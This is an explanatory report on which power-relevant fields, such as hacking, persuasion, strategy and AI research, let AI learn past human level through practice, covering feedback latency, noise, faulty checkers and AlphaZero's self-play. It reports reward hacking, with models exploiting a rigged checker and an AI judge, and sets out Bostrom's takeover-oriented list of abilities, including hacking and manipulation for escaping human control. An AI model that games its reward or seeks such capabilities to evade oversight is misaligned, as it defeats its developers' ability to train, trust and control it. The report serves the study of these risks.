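# Which strategically important domains allow AI to learn past human level without human data

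## What the question asks

An AI system can learn a skill by copying people or by practising and keeping what works. Large language models (programs that learn to answer questions and write software by learning to continue text) gained most of their wide range of abilities by copying. A smaller set of systems has gone further in narrower fields through practice. In chess and Go, programs that played against themselves became better than any human player, and one of them never studied a human game.

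Some fields, such as hacking, weapons design and persuading voters, affect who holds power far more than board games do. If AI can learn them through practice as well as it learned Go, the record of what people have done won't limit how good it can become. If practice works in only some of these fields, AI will surpass people unevenly, and it will be important to know which fields those are.

### Copying and practising

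Researchers call the copying method imitation learning, and the records it uses human demonstrations. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) gives the standard definition. The data are pairs of a situation $s_i$ and the action $a_i$ that an expert took in it, and training adjusts the system to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$-\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the system takes action $a$ in situation $s$. Training raises the probability of the expert's choice in every recorded situation, but the formula doesn't measure whether that choice was good. The recordings also don't show what would have happened if the expert had acted differently, and the system's errors compound once it drifts into a situation that no expert recorded.

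Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. The system makes attempts, something scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is the reward. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe a version now common for language models, in which the system makes a group of attempts at the same problem and each attempt $i$ gets a weight:

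$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If a model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem and gets two right (reward 1) and six wrong (reward 0), the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each attempt in proportion to its weight.

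Imitation and reinforcement learning both work by raising the probability of certain actions. Imitation takes those actions from a person's record and treats them all as worth copying. Reinforcement learning uses the system's own attempts and weights them by result, so it can strengthen something no person has ever done. But if all eight attempts fail, none of them stands out from the average and the system learns nothing. A beginner at a hard task nearly always fails, which is largely why developers usually have a system copy people first.

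A model trained only to imitate people can sometimes outperform all of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model only on records of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. Part of the reason is that the model always picked its most probable move instead of drawing one at random. Different players blunder in different ways, so the blunders tend to cancel out. *Echo* (2026) therefore goes too far when it claims that imitation limits agents to the capabilities of their demonstrators.

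Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, measured the effect in a fully controlled setting. They invented a web of facts about fictional people and places, then simulated experts who each had only a fifth of the facts right and wrote down random errors for the rest. A small language model trained on the writing of 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions about the facts correctly. The paper describes two other ways a model can outperform its individual sources. It can learn each subject from the people who write about it most and know it best, and it can combine facts known to different experts. In all of these cases, the data already contained the right answer or the parts needed to assemble it. If every expert makes the same mistake, the model will learn it too. A model can therefore outperform every expert it copies, but it is much less clear that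 it can produce knowledge that none of them had any part of.

### Which skills bring power

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an influential list of six "cognitive superpowers", the abilities he thought would matter most to an AI that wanted to take control of the world. The middle column below follows *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, and the right-hand column gives the nearest ordinary field of work.

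| Superpower | What the AI would use it for | Nearest field |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own intelligence | AI research |
| Strategizing | Achieving distant goals, overcoming opposition | Military and political strategy |
| Social manipulation | Getting support, escaping human control | Persuasion |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control | Computer intrusion |
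| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport | Engineering and natural science |
| Economic productivity | Making money | Software and other paid work |

Bostrom wrote the list with a takeover by the AI itself in mind, but it applies about as well to a company or government that owns the AI. A strategic domain is a field of skill in which being far better than everyone else would bring economic, military or political power. Games do not qualify, but they matter as the clearest case of learning by practice. Mathematics is a borderline case because it brings little power directly but is useful in several of the six fields on the list.

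Bostrom calls an ability "super" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2022) uses a similar list of abilities (research, engineering, strategy, hacking, persuasion) but requires only that a system outperform the best humans at the task. In this report, "past human level" means reliably outperforming the best humans at the task. A system that is merely faster or cheaper than an average worker does not qualify, however much money it makes.

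Skill alone does not guarantee power. In a review of Bostrom's book that the reading group quotes, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objects to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. One participant in the group's discussion gave the example of a trading AI that began to absorb much of the world's wealth, to which governments might respond by shutting the stock markets. Carlsmith also notes that the tasks that bring power can change a great deal as technology and society change. The list of strategically important domains is therefore a judgement about the present world, and some domains belong on it more clearly than others.

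### Three meanings of "without human data"

People use the phrase for at least three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

In the strictest sense, "without human data" means without any human examples. The standard case is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which learned to play entirely from games against itself. People still supplied the rules and decided that winning was the goal. Yang and colleagues note that, in training generally, a system can need less and less human supervision while people still provide its objectives, tools and environments.

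More loosely, "without human data" can include systems that start from human examples and then learn mostly from practice. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems, began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more, using another program to check its attempts.

The phrase can also mean that nobody demonstrates the task, but the system learns from people's reactions to what it does. Systems that choose advertisements learn this way, from whether people click. *Where is the world rich in feedback?*, an essay on where AI progress is likely to come from, lists click-throughs and purchases among the richest sources of reward outside games, mathematics and software.

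Starting from human data does not in principle prevent AI from surpassing the best humans, because the feedback AI gets during practice determines how far it can improve. Learning from people's reactions is more limited, because people react at human speed and there are only so many of them.

### The case for learning from experience

The best-known argument that AI must move from copying people to learning by practice comes from *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 chapter that Silver and Sutton, two central figures in reinforcement learning, wrote for the MIT Press book *Designing an Intelligence*. They contend that imitating people "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important tasks. New theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie outside what people understand, so human data cannot contain them.

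Their more original claim is that rewards based on human judgement limit what a system can learn. Developers already use reinforcement learning on language models, but much of it relies on what Silver and Sutton call human prejudgement, in which an expert scores the system's action before anyone has seen what it leads to. Suppose an expert rates the experiments that a research system proposes. A proposal that would have worked but seems foolish to the expert gets a low score, and training makes the system propose similar experiments less often. The system cannot find strategies that its rater fails to appreciate, and Silver and Sutton call the resulting ceiling "impenetrable".

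The alternative is a grounded reward, which comes from measuring what the action did. A person can supply one by judging the action after its consequences are known. In their example, someone who eats a cake and reports whether it was tasty gives a grounded reward, while an expert who only reads the recipe and judges it does not.

They support this with examples from history. A system that learned from human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one that learned 300 years ago would have reasoned in Newton's terms. People moved beyond each of these views by making hypotheses, running experiments and observing the results, which a system that only absorbs the thought of its own time cannot do.

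The argument is good and the ceiling is real, but "impenetrable" overstates it. The ceiling is probably higher than Silver and Sutton suggest, because judging is usually easier than doing. *Where is the world rich in feedback?* points out that recognising a good book is much easier than writing one, and the same seems to hold for language models that judge text. A system that trains on expert judgement could therefore become much better at the task than the expert, and would stall only where the expert can no longer tell better from worse.

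Silver and Sutton raise the larger difficulty themselves. Reinforcement learning agents had mastered backgammon, Go, poker and StarCraft before language models took over the field, but they "did not leap the gap" from simulated problems with a single exact reward to open-ended problems with many vague ones. Silver and Sutton expect the next generation to succeed because newer agents can act on computers and in the world, and because the world offers many signals to measure, such as profit, exam results, error rates, energy consumption and carbon dioxide. For vague goals, they propose a reward function that selects among these signals. If a user asked to get fitter, the system would optimise some mix of heart rate, sleep and steps, and adjust the mix over time based on the user's satisfaction.

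Having many signals does not ensure that an agent can learn from them. One of Silver and Sutton's examples is an agent that aims to reduce global warming and is rewarded based on measured carbon dioxide levels. There is only one atmosphere, it responds over years, and billions of people affect it at the same time, so the agent would have almost no way of telling whether its last action helped. Another example is an agent that looks for stronger materials and is rewarded partly by a simulator, and that part of the reward can be no more accurate than the simulator. Silver and Sutton also concede that new drugs will still need lengthy trials, and they suggest that such delays may slow AI's self-improvement.

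The physicist Kyle Cranmer made a similar point on a panel with Silver in September 2025. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) reports that Cranmer expected the method to work well where a system can run many experiments quickly and almost for free, but expected problems where each trial on a physical system is slow and expensive. His fellow panellist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad described steering the proton beam at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where a single bad attempt would melt the beam pipe. Silver agreed that the method belongs in areas where mistakes are small.

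Silver and Sutton have since started companies based on their view, which is a reason to take it seriously but also gives them a financial interest in it. Silver's start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs, and investors value it at five billion dollars, as Kahn (2026) reported in September in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

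### The argument in five premises

Silver and Sutton's case, together with the worry about where good feedback is to be had, makes an argument whose steps can fail separately.

1. Imitation alone does not take a system far past its source. Zhang and colleagues' chess model beat every player it learned from, and nobody has established how far the pooling of many sources can go.
2. Going further requires new information, which the human record does not contain. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) challenges this with the claim that, for a learner with limited computing power, computation on existing data can itself create useful information.
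3. The new information comes from feedback on a great many attempts. People learn from far less data than language models do, so a better algorithm might need only a few attempts, and some methods that Yang and colleagues survey dispense with outside feedback altogether by rewarding a model for certainty or for agreement among its own answers.
4. Domains differ in how well they supply such feedback. Learned judges and written scoring guides might even out the differences by giving essays or plans a usable score, although, as Yang and colleagues warn, these scores remain stand-ins for the real aim.
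5. Several strategic domains supply it badly. Simulators, or experiments that AI systems run themselves, might make up for what the world returns only slowly or at great expense.

If all five premises hold, AI that learns by practice should pass the best humans in some strategic domains well before others, and in the slower ones it should stay near the level of the people it copied. The conclusion could still fail in two ways. First, skill from the domains rich in feedback might carry over to the rest. *Where is the world rich in feedback?* reports little sign of this in OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model that made large gains in mathematics and code but almost none in writing, though o1 is now an old model. Second, an AI might use its skill in one domain to gain skill in the others. Bostrom's example is an AI that is strong in AI research and might use that strength to build the social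 skills it lacks.

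## What makes feedback good enough to learn from

Feedback can be slow, resource-intensive or wrong, and each fault limits learning differently. Latency is the time between an attempt and its score. Resource use includes the computing, materials and people's time that each additional scored attempt takes, as well as any damage a failed attempt does. Reliability is how closely the score matches the task's purpose.

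Suppose a system learns in $S$ successive rounds and makes $B$ attempts in each, with latency $L$ and cost $c$ per attempt. If all the attempts in a round run side by side, the time $T$ and the total cost $C$ are at least:

$$T = S \times L \qquad\qquad C = S \times B \times c$$

The number of attempts per round appears in the formula for cost but not in the one for time, so a rich developer can buy more attempts but still has to wait for each round's results. Reliability affects both formulas indirectly, because the system needs more attempts to learn the same thing from a noisy score. More attempts can make up for noise, but not for some other, worse errors.

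The damage caused by mistakes is easy to overlook, but in some domains it is the main obstacle to collecting feedback. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero. The cars improved through a similar loop, since better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. This took more than two decades, compared with hours for AlphaZero, because safety limited how far developers could scale up each round.

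### Three lists of conditions

The AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a "verifier's law" in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). It holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI on it, and that AI will eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. Wei considers a task easier to verify when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, each solution takes seconds to check, many can be checked at once, the check tracks quality closely, and the score ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

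In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave a shorter list of requirements for the environment in which an AI practises. It must be resettable, so that each attempt can start afresh, efficient, so that the AI can make many attempts, and rewardable, meaning that an automatic process scores each one.

In 2023, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt asked the slightly different question of which tasks the language models of 2030 would affect most. He expected these tasks to suit AI's particular strengths and to need only outside data that is quick to collect. He also expected them either to divide into parts that AI can do reliably or to come with clear, automatic feedback.

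| Condition | Wei | Karpathy | Steinhardt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear, automatic score | Objective truth | Rewardable | Clear, automatable feedback, or reliable subtasks |
| Low latency | Fast to verify | Efficient | Data quick to collect |
| Many attempts at once | Scalable to verify | Efficient | Not listed |
| Low cost | Not listed | Efficient | Data easy to collect |
| Little noise | Low noise | Not listed | Not listed |
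| A graded score | Continuous reward | Not listed | Not listed |
| A fresh start each time | Not listed | Resettable | Not listed |
| A learner that starts out capable | Not listed | Not listed | Suits AI's strengths |
| Room above human level | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

All three ask for an automatic score and quick attempts. Only Karpathy also asks for a way to start over, which rules out much of politics, since nobody can rerun an election to try a different campaign. Only Steinhardt asks how good the AI is to begin with, which matters because a system that always fails has no successes to reinforce. Only Wei asks for a graded score. *Where is the world rich in feedback?* points out that a yes-or-no checker doesn't show how to improve a failed attempt. Wei suggests averaging yes-or-no results over many problems, which shows whether a model is improving overall but doesn't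 help with a problem the model has never solved.

Wei's evidence for the law is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks (standard tests) that researchers have proposed, and that virtually all the popular ones of the past decade have the first four properties. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei notes, a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular, which leaves few results on hard-to-check tasks for comparison. His explanation is more persuasive. A network learns most when it can take many steps with a lot of signal in each, and slow or noisy checking reduces both.

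None of the lists covers where the checker's knowledge comes from. *Rethinking Verifiability*, a blog post, separates problems that come with their own check, such as a program with tests, from problems that need an answer key, such as competition mathematics. Without the key, checking a competition answer is almost as hard as finding it. This makes a large difference for passing human level, because a key normally exists only for problems somebody has already solved. A system may well apply what it learns from solved problems to unsolved ones, but it gets no score on the unsolved ones.

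### Why more attempts do not cure latency

Suppose a skill takes 1,000 successive rounds to learn, each building on the results of the one before. Learning it takes 17 minutes at one second a round, 2.7 years at one day a round, and 2,000 years at two years a round, the length of a term in the US House of Representatives. These times are the same whether the system makes ten attempts in each round or ten million.

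The number of rounds is only illustrative, but it is plausible. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes training a language model on legal reasoning for 476 steps, after the model had already learned to read and write from human text.

More attempts per round do reduce the number of rounds, up to a point. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out where that point lies. At each step, training estimates from a batch of examples which way to adjust the model. A small batch gives a poor estimate, so doubling it nearly doubles the progress per step. A large batch already gives almost the right direction, and doubling it again mostly wastes computing. Their formula for the trade-off is:

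$$\frac{S}{S_{\min}} - 1 = \left(\frac{E}{E_{\min}} - 1\right)^{-1}$$

A run uses $S$ steps and $E$ examples to reach a given level of skill, and $S_{\min}$ and $E_{\min}$ are the fewest of each that could suffice. If $S_{\min}$ is 1,000, a developer who uses twice the minimum number of examples needs 2,000 steps. Using 11 times the minimum reduces the steps to 1,100, and using 101 times reduces them to 1,010, but no number of examples reduces them below 1,000.

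McCandlish and colleagues tested this on image recognition, language, Atari games and the complex video game Dota 2, and found that their estimate of the largest useful batch was right to within an order of magnitude. But *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) found little correlation between this estimate and the best batch size for reinforcement learning methods that learn to predict the value of each action.

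A more important exception is that some problems need very few rounds. If a researcher can list all the options in advance and only wants to know which is best, the system can test them all at once, drop the worst and test the rest again. *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration* (2025) analyses such problems and gives a method in which the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the number of samples needed. Latency is therefore much less of an obstacle to choosing among a thousand known compounds than to inventing one through a thousand successive improvements. In most domains, surpassing the best humans is probably more like the second task, because the best option is usually one that nobody has listed.

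Running more copies of a model doesn't shorten the wait for feedback on long tasks. Steinhardt estimated in 2023 that a million copies of one model, learning in parallel and sharing what they learned, could gather 2,500 years of human experience in a day. That would be an enormous advantage on tasks that last an hour, but none of the copies would have seen how a two-year project turned out.

The usual way around long latency is to score something that shows up sooner. A drug trial can measure whether tumours shrink instead of whether patients live longer, and a campaign can look at polls instead of votes. This often helps, but the quicker score is less reliable.

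### How noise multiplies the attempts

Chance affects the result of many tasks, so that a better plan sometimes loses to a worse one. How many attempts does it take to tell them apart? Call the success rate $p$ and the improvement $\delta$. If a developer tries each of two versions $n$ times, the gap between their observed success rates varies by chance with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$. Statisticians usually accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For that, the true gap has to be about 2.8 of these standard deviations, which gives:

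$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

Distinguishing a 51% success rate from a 50% one takes about 40,000 attempts per version. If the better version succeeds 60% of the time, about 400 are enough, because a gap ten times as large needs a hundredth of the attempts.

An AI can make 80,000 attempts at a computer game in an afternoon. If each attempt costs $1,000, the same number costs $80 million. Some domains don't offer that many attempts at any price. The United States, for example, has held only 60 presidential elections.

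A learning system doesn't have to be this sure before every adjustment. McCandlish and colleagues note that many small steps in slightly wrong directions average out to movement in the right one. So the system doesn't need 40,000 attempts for each step, but it still has to gather a comparable amount of evidence over the course of training.

Running attempts in parallel reduces noise but not latency, and long tasks tend to suffer from both. McCandlish and colleagues predicted that noise would be larger in complex reinforcement learning tasks, partly because the system has to work out which of its many actions led to a result. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) reports measurements consistent with this. Noise grew with both the length and the complexity of tasks, though the paper used simulated tasks and only one random starting point for each training run. If this holds generally, long tasks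 need more attempts as well as more time per attempt.

### Errors that a system can learn to exploit

Noise of this sort comes from the task. The checker can also be wrong, by accepting bad answers (false positives) or rejecting good ones (false negatives). Write $\rho^+$ for the share of bad answers it accepts and $\rho^-$ for the share of good answers it rejects. If the errors are otherwise random, the strength of the learning signal is proportional to:

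$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes $J$ as a measure of how far a checker is from random guessing. A checker that accepts 10% of bad answers and rejects 20% of good ones has a $J$ of 0.7, so the system should learn roughly 70% as fast as it would with a perfect checker. If $J$ is zero, the system learns nothing, and if $J$ is negative, training makes it worse.

Language models can tolerate a surprising amount of random error. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers, and one of these reversed the reward on 40% of the questions in a mathematics training set. The model still climbed from 5% to 72% on a standard test, against 76% with correct rewards. (Another model collapsed when the researchers reversed only 30%, so the tolerance varies a lot.)

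Errors with a pattern are far more dangerous. In another experiment in the review, researchers rigged the checker on arithmetic problems to accept wrong answers that contained the word "python". The model learned to include the word and ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% when the checker was not rigged. When the checker accepted such answers only half the time, the model did not learn the trick. A similar failure happened by accident when one team trained a model using an AI judge that wrongly favored openings that sound like reasoning, and 94% of the model's outputs came to consist of only the phrase "Thought Process:".

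Such errors matter more as optimisation gets stronger. Suppose one output in a million fools the checker into giving its highest score. A system that writes ten answers and keeps the highest-scoring one has about a one in 100,000 chance of keeping a bad one. A system that writes ten million will almost certainly keep a bad one, even though the checker is just as accurate. An error rate that nobody would notice in ordinary use can therefore ruin a long training run, because training searches for high scores, including those the checker gives by mistake.

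Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurements of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Much reinforcement learning on language models relies on a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. Collecting enough human comparisons to map the effect would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised answers against the smaller models, and then scored those answers with the large one.

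The small model's score kept rising. The large model's score rose at first and then fell. When the system simply wrote many answers and kept the one the small model liked best, the true reward followed this curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ measures how far optimisation has moved the system from its starting behaviour, $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement, and $\beta$ is how quickly the errors reduce that improvement. The true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then declines. For reinforcement learning the curve is slightly different, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, but it also rises and then falls. Larger reward models had smaller values of $\beta$, so developers could optimise against them further before the true reward declined.

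Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the model would keep rewarding length far past the point where length helps. Random noise in the reward model cannot explain the fall. They show that if the score were the true reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, optimisation would raise the true reward by less than the score but would never lower it. If the noise and the true reward had equal variance, half of every apparent gain would be real.

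An imperfect score does not always make a model worse, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is always too high by the same amount, which does no harm because it still ranks the answers correctly. Errors do harm when they favour the behaviour that optimisation is already pushing towards. *Better Call Reward* shows this happening in law, where persuasive style and sound judgement are easy to confuse. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, the legal model's training score rose while its accuracy on a small set of unseen questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, its accuracy on a larger test had fallen by 43 percentage points, and its answers had become longer, with more citations and more legal jargon.

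Can better judges solve this? More human data helps, but very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the gain in true reward when the reward model has learned from $M$ comparisons:

$$\text{gain} \lesssim \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(pM)\}}$$

$K$ is the amount of optimisation ($d^2$ in Gao and colleagues' notation), $\sigma$ is how much the possible answers vary in quality, and $p$ is the fraction of the $M$ comparisons that are relevant to a given question. Once $K$ passes $\log(pM)$, only more comparisons can raise the limit, not more optimisation. Doubling the limit then means raising $pM$ to its fourth power, so a developer with 600 relevant comparisons would need about 130 billion.

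Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people, and it fitted well. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain. They also selected and reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training one. Either shape implies severely diminishing returns, a more precise version of the ceiling that Silver and Sutton described.

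Another remedy is to keep updating the judge as the system changes. Gao and colleagues calculated that this should delay the decline, and in practice it does somewhat. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports repeatedly updating a reward model from an expert model's numerical scores. Each update brought the reward model back into agreement with the expert, but the system over-optimised the new version within 200 steps. A reward model that also learned from the expert's written comments held up considerably better.

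It is also hard to predict how much optimization a judge can take before its scores become unreliable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that reward models that reason before giving a verdict do better on fixed tests than those that answer directly, but that this advantage often reverses once a system trains against them. And a judge's accuracy can change as the learner improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. It also rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with under 1% for the easiest quarter. This pattern is especially harmful for a system trying to pass human level, because such a system most needs correct scores on the hardest problems.

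Wei's fourth property, "low noise", is too weak a condition because a score can track quality closely on average and still be badly wrong about the unusual answers that a strong optimiser finds. The rules of chess determine who has won just as reliably however strong the player gets, but few strategic domains have such a dependable checker.

### Room above human level

Even perfect feedback can't take an AI past human level where the best humans already do as well as any system could. For example, no amount of practice lets anyone predict fair coin tosses correctly more than half the time on average. Room above human level is therefore a separate condition, and none of the three lists includes it.

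Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has little room to improve on human performance in some of the domains people worry about most. They expect AI to far outperform people at relatively few real-world thinking tasks. Chess is one of them, because it rewards calculating faster than people can. In many other tasks, they think, chance sets an "irreducible error" and people are already close to it. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interest. Researchers have begun to test both predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor stress self-interest because many tests of persuasion ask subjects to give up very little. In one test, people gave a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway.

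Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and forecasts are scored in a common way, by squaring the difference between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A perfect forecaster says 70% and gets an average penalty of 0.21, while someone who says 60% gets 0.22. Of that 0.22, 0.21 is irreducible error, meaning that it comes from chance and no forecaster can remove it. Establishing which forecaster was better would take around 660 questions like this one, by the same statistical standard as before.

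But a small edge can still bring a lot of power if there are enough chances to use it. Somebody who wins 51% of even bets has about a 98% chance of being ahead after 10,000 independent ones. Elections are far less frequent than trades, so a small edge matters much more in trading than in political strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that their predictions are hard to make precise, because it is unclear how much to allow for people's "minor" limitations, such as limited patience in persuasion. That allowance could matter a great deal, since someone who never tires of an argument may win it for that reason alone.

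The weakest part of the argument is the claim that people are already near the limit. They could only have got there by learning, and human experts need good feedback too. The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments, where feedback is quick and accurate, from wicked ones, where it is missing, late or misleading. One of his examples is a physician in early twentieth-century New York who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined patients by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between them. His predictions kept coming true because he was infecting the patients, so experience only made him trust his method more.

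In 2009 Daniel Kahneman, a well-known sceptic of expert intuition, and Gary Klein, who had spent his career documenting its successes, published a joint paper on when to trust it. They agreed that the environment must contain regular patterns and that the expert must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. Fire commanders often meet both conditions, but stock pickers do not.

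Kahneman and Klein's first condition, that a domain has usable patterns, gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support. Kahneman and Klein thought that long-term political events had almost no such patterns, and if so, nobody could forecast them well, even with a computer. But where patterns exist and people have had poor feedback on them, the human record shows very little about what is possible, and human performance may be far below it. Chess is another reason not to assume that experts are near the limit. Its players had excellent feedback and centuries of written analysis, and programs still far surpassed them, although chess involves no chance and so has no irreducible error of the kind that elections have.

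Poor feedback thus makes people easier to surpass, but it also makes it harder for AI to learn to surpass them. AI's clearest advantage here is that it can pool cases. A physician who treats fifty patients with a rare disease, and hears years later how a few of them fared, can't learn much from them. A system with the records of fifty thousand patients might, and it doesn't have to wait, because the outcomes are already recorded. Those records can help it find the best of the treatments physicians have used, but they contain no results for treatments nobody has tried.

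## Self-play in games with fixed rules

In self-play, a system improves by competing against copies of itself. A program that plays a board game can try any legal move and see the result at once, which a system that learns from medical records cannot do. Self-play has produced the clearest cases of AI passing human level without human data, as well as some failures that show what the method depends on.

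### How AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero begins with a neural network whose settings are random. The network takes a board position and gives two outputs: a probability for each legal move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a number $v$ between −1 and 1 that estimates how the game will end. At first both are meaningless. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a loop that makes them better:

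1. To choose a move, the program explores 800 possible continuations. It favours moves that the network considers likely, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has not yet explored much. The share of the search that each move receives, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, is usually a better guide than $\mathbf{p}$, because the search has looked at what happens next.
2. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules give the result $z$, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
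3. Training adjusts the network to bring $v$ closer to $z$ and $\mathbf{p}$ closer to $\boldsymbol{\pi}$.
4. The adjusted network plays the next games.

Apart from a small term that stops the network's settings from growing too large, step 3 minimises this quantity:

$$(z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p}$$

The first part ties the estimates, and so the whole process, to the results of real games. The second part is nearly the same as the formula for imitating an expert, except that the expert is the program's own search, which improves whenever the network does.

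People gave the program the exact rules, the grid layout of the board, the typical number of legal moves (which sets how much it experiments) and a maximum game length. They gave it no example games or advice on strategy.

The loop needed a lot of computing power. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate games, and the chess version played 44 million in nine hours. A person playing ten games a day would need 12,000 years to play that many.

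The final results, in *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), show that the program overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. It took two hours to overtake Elmo, the champion program at shogi (Japanese chess), and 30 hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol. Full training took nine hours for chess, 12 for shogi and 13 days for Go. In a match of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155, lost six and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its games against Elmo and 61% against AlphaGo Zero, an earlier self-taught Go program. These opponents were all programs, but programs had already overtaken the best human players in all three games.

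AlphaZero found the most common human chess openings by itself, so people had evidently got a lot right over centuries of study. It also departed from human practice, for example by giving up pieces early for an advantage that came much later.

Self-play works partly because a copy of the program is always an opponent of the right strength. A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game and learns nothing. If a player wins a fraction $p$ of its games, the variance of the results is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.01 for a player who wins one game in a hundred. Self-play keeps the match even from the first random moves. *Where is the world rich in feedback?* compares this to a curriculum in which most games fall at the edge of what the program can do. An evenly matched opponent matters most above human level, where no person could be one.

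### Why knowledge of human play isn't needed

AlphaZero practised only against itself, so it isn't obvious that it should beat anyone else. Game theory supplies the reason. In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Let $u(x, y)$ be the first player's average result when the players use strategies $x$ and $y$, so that the second player's average is $-u(x, y)$. A pair of strategies $(x^*, y^*)$ is an equilibrium if neither player can do better by switching alone. For every other $x$ and $y$, that means:

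$$u(x, y^*) \le u(x^*, y^*) \le u(x^*, y)$$

The right-hand inequality guarantees that the first player does at least as well as before if the second player switches from $y^*$ to any other strategy. When the players alternate sides, the equilibrium result averages zero, so a player who uses equilibrium strategies can't lose on average to anyone. The formula doesn't include the opponent's habits, so the program needs no record of how people play.

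Equilibrium strategies from separate training runs also produce exactly the equilibrium result when they play each other, although neither trained against the other. If $x^*$ comes from one equilibrium and $y'$ from another, $x^*$ guarantees the first player at least that result, and $y'$ guarantees that the first player gets no more.

An equilibrium strategy guarantees only that a player won't lose on average. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move at random a third of the time. This breaks even against everyone, even someone who always plays rock and would lose every game to a player who always chose paper. In chess and Go, equilibrium play does beat people in practice, because they make mistakes that lose even to an opponent who isn't trying to exploit them.

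To succeed, self-play also has to converge, as Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) state in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, but it may not. A program that learns to beat its latest version can go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, winning at every step without ever improving. Much of the technical work on self-play aims to prevent such cycles.

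### Drivers who learn different sides of the road

Driving has two good equilibria, one where everybody keeps left and one where everybody keeps right. In either, a driver gains nothing by switching alone. But the inequality that protected the chess player from changes in the opponent's strategy fails here, because both drivers lose if the other one switches sides. A driver who has learned a perfect strategy in one country will therefore crash in a country where people drive on the other side.

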